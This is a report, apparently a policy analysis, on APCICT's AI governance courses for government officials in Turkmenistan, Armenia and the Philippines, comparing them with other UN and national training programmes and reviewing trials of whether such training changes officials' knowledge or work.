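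Most of the other changes for Turkmenistan are in the course description. The objectives refer to the national strategy, economic diversification and the country's administrative structures, instead of the "board oversight" in the Yerevan version. Session 5 adds an item on testing and assurance (checking that an AI system works as intended and giving others reason to rely on it). It drops items on talent and partnerships, which seems a pity for a country at what APCICT calls an early stage of adoption.

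No session in the Ashgabat course covers Turkmen law, and the timetable lists no local speaker, so participants would mostly have to relate the frameworks to Turkmenistan themselves during the exercises. The target audience still includes "non-executive directors", presumably left over from a course for companies. The regional programme in Incheon had more outside speakers. A law professor from Singapore, a professor from Bangalore and a specialist from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) all gave guest talks on the day devoted to trustworthy AI.

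### Teaching a rights-based approach in Turkmenistan

In its description of the course, APCICT cites Turkmenistan's "strong state-driven development model" as one reason senior officials need training in governance. The same model makes a rights-based approach hard to apply. Such an approach works best where people harmed by an AI system can complain to an independent court or regulator and journalists can report on failures. Turkmenistan has very little independent oversight or press freedom. Freedom House, a US organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, has for years given it one of the lowest scores in the world, and the government blocks much of the internet.

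The first argument for engagement is that the government was going to write a strategy anyway. UNDP had already held a seminar on it with the Ministry of Communications in March, four months before APCICT's course (UNDP, 2026). Much of the AI that officials handle will also be routine, such as software that sorts applications or answers questions about benefits. Errors in these systems can harm people, and a manager can correct them without challenging the government. The course teaches UNESCO's Recommendation, which says AI should not be used for mass surveillance, so an official who wanted to raise the subject would at least have a UN text to cite.

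APCICT put more emphasis on rights in Ashgabat than in Yerevan. Only the Ashgabat outcomes mention "citizen protections" and "safeguarding rights", and the exercise on human rights is twice as long as the one in Yerevan.

The doubts are still serious. The exercise asks officials to discuss human rights violations in front of colleagues and perhaps superiors, and a careful group will pick a harmless example. The plan does not name surveillance, courts or independent oversight. The rest of the course helps ministries adopt AI, and a government with better data and trained staff can also monitor its citizens more effectively. A UN course may also lend such a programme some respectability.

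The course could plausibly improve ordinary public services, but there is little reason to expect it to restrain the police or security agencies. The finished strategy would be a better guide than the concept note. The case for engagement would look much stronger if the strategy limited surveillance and gave people a way to contest decisions made with AI.

### Attendance, ratings and effects on policy

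APCICT's figures on its reach cover the Academy as a whole. In March 2022, APCICT (2022) stated that 36 countries used the curriculum and that modules were available in 16 languages. Those figures predate all the AI modules. The Centre's website now gives 40 countries and 13 languages. Translations do not normally disappear, so APCICT has probably changed what it counts, perhaps by leaving out retired modules.

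There is no public figure for how many officials have taken an AI course or what share of them were women. The closest to an attendance figure for any of the 17 courses is the count of 18 agencies in Manila. By comparison, ITU reported that 46 people attended a workshop on gender and AI policy in Jakarta in February 2023. ESCAP described its digital work in 2025 to a UN commission on science and technology, and used APCICT's workshops for women entrepreneurs as its example of the Centre's training. It gave the workshops' dates and subjects but not their attendance or results, and did not report on the AI courses.

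The Governing Council may have seen more information about results than the public has. APCICT's activities paper for the Council's September 2026 session covers the period since 5 November 2025, including all the 2026 courses, but it does not seem to be readily available to the public. Members are invited in the session's agenda to suggest how the Centre could "enhance the impact" of its training, which they could do much better if they had the results. The independent evaluation that APCICT presented to the Council in November 2020 was too early to cover any AI module. The evaluation that ESCAP planned for 2025 could provide some of the missing information.

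APCICT probably collects participants' opinions, because the timetables for Incheon in 2022 and 2025 and for Manila in October 2025 end with an evaluation. The timetables for Yerevan and Ashgabat end with a wrap-up and don't mention an evaluation.

Even complete figures on attendance and satisfaction would not show what participants learned. Attendance shows whether a course reached the people it was for, and the share of women shows whether hosts invited them fairly. Attendance totals can count one official several times if the same person attends several courses. Trainers can use ratings to find out whether a session was too long or too technical. But ratings are a poor measure of learning, because participants fill in the form before they have tried to use anything they were taught, and may give high marks because they liked the trainer or enjoyed a break from the office. Officials may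 also hesitate to criticise a course that their own ministry organised.

A short test before and after the course would show whether officials had learned the material, and repeating it some months later would show how much they remembered. APCICT could also follow up on the actions that groups in Manila were to propose and the roadmaps that groups in Ashgabat were to write. It would take only a few emails to ask each agency six months later which of these it had carried out. The answers would need some checking, since an agency might have set up an ethics committee even without the course.

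Effects on policy are harder to trace. ECO said the discussions at its webinar contributed to a new regional ICT strategy, in which it expects AI to be a main subject. That is the most direct link to policy that any host has reported, but ECO did not identify anything in the strategy that changed as a result. In the Philippines, policy came first, and the President's instruction to teach AI was the reason for DAP's course.

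The effect of APCICT's course would be particularly hard to isolate in Turkmenistan, because several organisations had trained its officials within a few months. ITU (2025) held a course on digital administration and AI in Ashgabat in November 2025, with the Ministry of Communications and the state telecommunications company. In December, UNDP (2025) brought in Estonia's e-Governance Academy to teach civil servants about cybersecurity and AI. The local news site Turkmenportal reported that 80 officials, IT specialists and academic staff attended those courses. UNDP's seminar on the strategy itself followed in March. The government may have settled much of the strategy's text before APCICT's course in July, and finding out whether the course changed it would require comparing drafts from before and after that month.

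## How other AI training for officials compares

Several UN agencies train officials in AI, and some governments train their own staff. Some of these programmes are much longer than APCICT's courses, and ITU grades its participants. Almost none have published evidence that officials learned anything. The best study of whether officials learn from such training comes from Pakistan's courts.

ITU taught an online course on AI in the public sector in January and February 2025. The course was a shortened version of a master's programme from universities in Madrid and Milan, and participants finished by designing an AI-based public service and explaining how they would govern it. In June 2026 ITU held a course on AI governance in Sarajevo with the Regional School of Public Administration (ReSPA), which trains officials in the Western Balkans. UNDP's *AI for Government* is a course for ministries,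 government teams and members of parliament. UNESCO's course for Egyptian civil servants, which AI Spectrum India reported on, ran from March to May 2026.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, publishes workbooks called *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice*. They include explanations and group activities, with separate copies for facilitators, so an agency can run its own workshops. iGOT Karmayogi, the Indian government's online training platform for its employees, is by far the largest programme. Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Prioritising AI, Digital Skills Training for Civil Servants* reports that it had more than 17 million registered users in July 2026.

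### Admission and length

| Programme | Audience and admission | Length | Cost and funder | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APCICT's AI courses | Mostly senior officials, by invitation | Up to four days; 12 hours in Ashgabat | Fees not known; Korea provides nearly all of APCICT's funding | 13 for the Academy as a whole |
| ITU online course, 2025 | Officials, regulators and ICT staff; 30 places, by application | 40 hours over about five weeks | Free; EU | English |
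| ITU Sarajevo course, 2026 | Officials, regulators, companies and civil society from the Western Balkans and Eastern Partnership; 30 places, by application | 42.5 hours, mostly over five days in person | Free, with meals and accommodation; EU | English |
| UNDP's AI for Government | Officials and members of parliament; 15 to 40 people | Flexible | Not known | English, French, Spanish |
| UNESCO training in Egypt, 2026 | More than 90 civil servants from 25 ministries | Three parts; hours not known | Fees not known; European Commission | Not known |
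| Turing workbooks | Anyone who wants to run a workshop | Not fixed | Free; funder not known | English |
| India's iGOT Karmayogi | Government employees | About one to four hours for each AI course | Fees not known; Indian government | 23 for the platform as a whole |

Officials can apply to ITU directly if they speak fluent English and meet the entry requirements. APCICT invites participants, which suits a governance course because junior analysts don't have the authority to set up an ethics committee. ITU's English requirement would exclude many senior officials in Central and Southeast Asia, and few heads of department could spare 40 hours for a course.

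But invitations don't reach most of the people who use AI at work. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public employees in several countries, found that frontline staff use generative AI at least as much as their colleagues but know less about the rules. It recommends that employers pass on guidance through supervisors and induction, and attach it to the tools. A two-day course for directors could help if the directors then passed on guidance in these ways. Open online courses are another way to reach junior staff. UNESCO and Oxford University's business school launched a free one for officials in November 2025 (Tränkner, *Equpping policymakers for the AI-Era*, 2025).

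ITU has more time, so it does more with similar material. Participants in Sarajevo had to pass five online lessons, which take about two and a half hours altogether, before they arrived. That left about 40 hours for simulations, role play and group work. They spent part of the last day presenting five-year governance roadmaps for their country or institution, which instructors and other participants reviewed. In Ashgabat, APCICT allowed 75 minutes for each agency's roadmap. APCICT already has an e-learning platform, so it could move its introduction to AI online in the same way and gain more than an hour for exercises without asking officials to stay longer.

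India has taken the opposite approach, offering very short courses to very large numbers of officials. Tea Board India's *Indicative List of AI courses* (2026) includes a 58-minute introduction to generative AI and a 2-hour-42-minute course on AI in public governance. ThePrint's *High priority accorded to building civil services’ capacity in AI* reported 105 courses on AI and emerging technologies in March 2026, and by July there were 218.

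India's published results are counts that cover every subject on the platform. Central Chronicle's *Mission Karmayogi onboards 1.49 crore users, strengthens civil services* (2026) reported more than 72.6 million course completions by February. Employees completed another 31.8 million during a nine-day campaign in April, according to News On AIR's *SĀDHANA Saptah 2026 recorded over 3.18 crore course completions* (2026). Because one campaign could add over two-fifths of the February total, completions probably measure official encouragement better than they measure learning. APCICT could not match these numbers and has little reason to try, since it is more useful to small states that cannot build their own platform.

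### Content and tests

| Programme | Use of AI tools or governance | Risks named | Test of learning | Public materials | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APCICT's AI courses | Mostly governance; some prompt writing | Bias, opacity, privacy, violations of rights | None known | Free modules | None on learning |
| ITU online course, 2025 | Both, with a focus on designing services | Ethical risks; effects on society and jobs | Quizzes, group work and a presentation; 70% to pass | Outline | None known |
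| ITU Sarajevo course, 2026 | Governance | Bias, opacity, deepfake scams, cyber risks, environmental harm | Online lessons, 80% to pass; group work and roadmap, 70% to pass | Outline | None on learning |
| UNDP's AI for Government | Both | Bias, lack of transparency and accountability | None known | Outline | None known |
| UNESCO training in Egypt, 2026 | Mostly safe use of tools | Data protection, confidentiality, bias, ethical risks | None known | Not known | Participants' own reports of greater confidence |
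| Turing workbooks | Governance and ethics | Ethical risks | Group activities; no test known | Full workbooks | None known |
| India's iGOT Karmayogi | Both | Varies by course | Not known | Platform for government employees | Registrations and completions |

ITU's governance course is stronger on cybersecurity than APCICT's outlines. When ITU taught an earlier version in Bangkok in December 2025, the online lessons covered data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and model inversion, in which an attacker recovers private data from a finished model. Officials then classified the threats to their own sector. Neither version of ITU's outline mentions loss of control over AI or the possible use of AI to make biological weapons, so APCICT is not unusual in having no separate headings for these subjects.

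The courses also differ in how much practice using AI they give officials. The Egyptian training taught civil servants to use AI tools safely in their daily work, whereas most of APCICT's sessions deal with frameworks and management. Some experience with a chatbot would help directors judge a supplier's demonstration or understand why staff paste confidential text into chatbots, even if they never need to write a good prompt themselves.

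ITU differs from the other providers in how it tests participants, and its two courses test different things. In the online course, three quizzes make up 30 per cent of the mark and the final presentation makes up half. In the Sarajevo course, group work and simulations made up 60 per cent of the grade, and the roadmap and a final reflection made up the rest. A certificate from Sarajevo therefore reflects participation and planning more than individual knowledge.

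ReSPA (2026) said the Sarajevo roadmaps covered priority risks, policy milestones and oversight, but gave no marks or pass rates. Its account is dated the opening day but describes the final presentations in the past tense, so ReSPA may have written parts of it in advance from the programme. If ITU published its quiz scores, they would be more informative than anything now available on the UN courses.

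### Where the UN courses overlap

Armenian officials had three chances to study AI governance between March and June 2026. ReSPA's *From readiness to action* (2026) describes a two-day training held with UNESCO in Zagreb in March for a region that included Armenia. APCICT planned its Yerevan course for the end of April, and ITU's Sarajevo course followed in June.

Egypt had a similar overlap. UNDP (2026) and GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, began a two-day course for senior officials in Cairo on 10 February, a few weeks before UNESCO's training. It is the closest of these courses to APCICT's in length and audience. The course taught GSMA's method for assessing how ready an institution is to use AI responsibly, while UNESCO linked its training to the RAM. Having two methods could be a problem for a ministry that starts with one and is then asked for the other, because it will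 have to repeat much of the work.

In Bangkok, APCICT planned its one-day course with Thailand's digital economy agency, and ITU followed five months later with the telecommunications regulator. Working with different hosts makes it easy for two UN bodies to train the same government without much contact with each other. It can also be useful, because a regulator and a digital agency have different needs. The risk of waste is greater in a small country, where the same few officials might be invited to every course.

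ITU also covers part of the region that APCICT's national AI courses have missed. Its *Workshop on AI Standards for increasing the efficiency of telecommunications/ICTs* (2025) describes a four-day event in Delhi that Japan funded for officials and specialists from six South Asian countries. ESCAP attended. The report lists 76 participants in its summary but 56 in its main text; the higher figure may include speakers or UN staff. ITU has since also advertised its EU-funded governance course in Delhi.

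Companies are becoming an alternative to UN trainers. In April 2026 the US-ASEAN Business Council, which represents American firms, helped organise hands-on AI training near Manila for more than 180 officials from 64 agencies (Virata, 2026, *Gov’t pushes practical AI adoption training*). APCICT's October course in Manila had reached 18 agencies. Firms can train many officials on up-to-date tools, but a UN course can be independent of suppliers.

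The UN bodies coordinate to some extent. eTrade for all's *Data governance for inclusive digital & AI futures* lists a 12-hour online course that ITU, UNDP and UNESCO organised together in March 2026. At governments' request, the UN's inter-agency working group on AI has also mapped the training that its members offer, and ITU hosts the map. In July 2026, it included a UN Women AI school for Asia and the Pacific and work by ESCAP's sister commission in Latin America, but apparently nothing from APCICT. The map doesn't divide countries or subjects among the programmes, so agencies can use it to spot duplication but aren't obliged to avoid it.

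UNESCO's AI Ethics Action Cohorts programme would complement APCICT's courses well. It gives officials from Africa and small island states six months of mentoring while they apply UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) to a real problem at home. A Pacific island official who had tried the RAM for a few hours at an APCICT regional course would be a good candidate for the UNESCO programme.

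### Studies of whether training works

No controlled trial appears to have tested whether a course on AI governance changes what officials know or decide. The closest one concerns the use of an AI tool. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. One group of 1,197 received JudgeGPT, a legal assistant built on Pakistani law, and took six 90-minute online classes on using it and checking its answers. Another 180 received JudgeGPT but took a general course on technology and law, which included machine learning and bias in AI. The remaining 182 took only the general course.

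Specific training greatly increased how much judges used AI. Compared with judges who had no access, those with specific training logged in about 56 more times and sent about 212 more prompts, while those with access and only the general course logged in about 10 more times and sent about 25 more prompts. Specific training also moved judges towards improving and summarising text, which AI does well, and away from open-ended legal questions whose answers are harder to check.

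Mehmood and colleagues also found that courts with more trained judges resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, where about a fifth of judges had the assistant and specific training, the gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 per cent, and appeals did not increase. This evidence is weaker than the usage logs because it compares whole districts, covers only one year after the training began, and cannot separate the training's effect from the assistant's. If the gain came entirely from the trained judges, each would have had to resolve nearly a third more cases while sending about five prompts a week, which seems a large increase for so little use.

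The judges had nine hours of classes, less than the Ashgabat timetable, so the trial does not suggest that two days are too short for an APCICT course. But their classes were spread over three weeks, with assignments in between, and taught them a tool they could use on their next case. The trial had no group without any course, so it does not show that general teaching about AI is useless, but it does suggest that general teaching alone will not get people to use a tool much. The result applies best to sessions such as the prompt-writing practice for the Philippine Senate. It is little evidence of whether a director will commission an impact assessment, and the published results do not include a test of the judges' knowledge.

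A trial at the Central Bank of Ireland shows why such training should be specific to the task. Researchers randomly varied access to AI and provided no structured training. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports that AI made work on a document task better and faster, but reduced quality by 12 per cent on a data task, with no significant gain in speed. Managers who knew only the first result could easily approve AI for tasks where it lowers quality.

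The nearest evidence on officials' knowledge comes from a course on behavioural economics. *Training Minds, Shaping Policies* (2026), from the Inter-American Development Bank, randomly assigned Latin American and Caribbean officials to take a seven-question test either before or after a short online course. Those tested afterwards scored 0.87 standard deviations higher, which would put the average official after the course above roughly four-fifths of those tested before it. This might exaggerate the gain, because people who dropped out could not take the later test, but scores also rose when the same people were compared before and after the course.

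That finding makes it plausible that officials would know more after a two-day AI course. It does not show how much they would remember months later or whether their policies would improve. The design would suit APCICT, because everyone takes the course and nobody has to sit the test twice. One course would have too few participants for a reliable result, but the Centre could use the same questions in several countries and combine the scores. The World Bank has registered a trial of another online course for public servants, also on a subject other than AI. *Training Public Servants in Government Analytics to Improve Government Administration* is due to finish at the end of December 2026.

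Ordinary before-and-after comparisons are less convincing, since officials also learn about AI from the news and from using it. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) links a structured method of using AI to higher productivity in two Brazilian government cases. Its author had proposed the AI course that the Federal District's school of government later approved, and two cases are too few to rule out other explanations. The method may interest poorer ministries because it uses free versions of commercial chatbots, loaded with the relevant legal texts and set not to share conversations for training.

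Most other evidence is self-assessment. Participants in Egypt reported more confidence, but a confident official may still be wrong about what an AI system can do. Britain at least recorded a baseline. Modern Civil Service's *One Big Thing 'AI for All' is live* (2025) reported that only 28 per cent of civil servants felt confident using AI at work before a national training campaign. The Cabinet Office does not seem to have published an evaluation of that campaign yet. It did evaluate the previous year's campaign, on innovation, and found that 161,152 people completed the online class.

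Records of use are slightly better evidence than ratings. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI, 2025) said that about 80 per cent of the country's 150,000 public officers had used the government's chatbot. That figure includes anyone who tried it once, and it does not show whether training contributed to that use.
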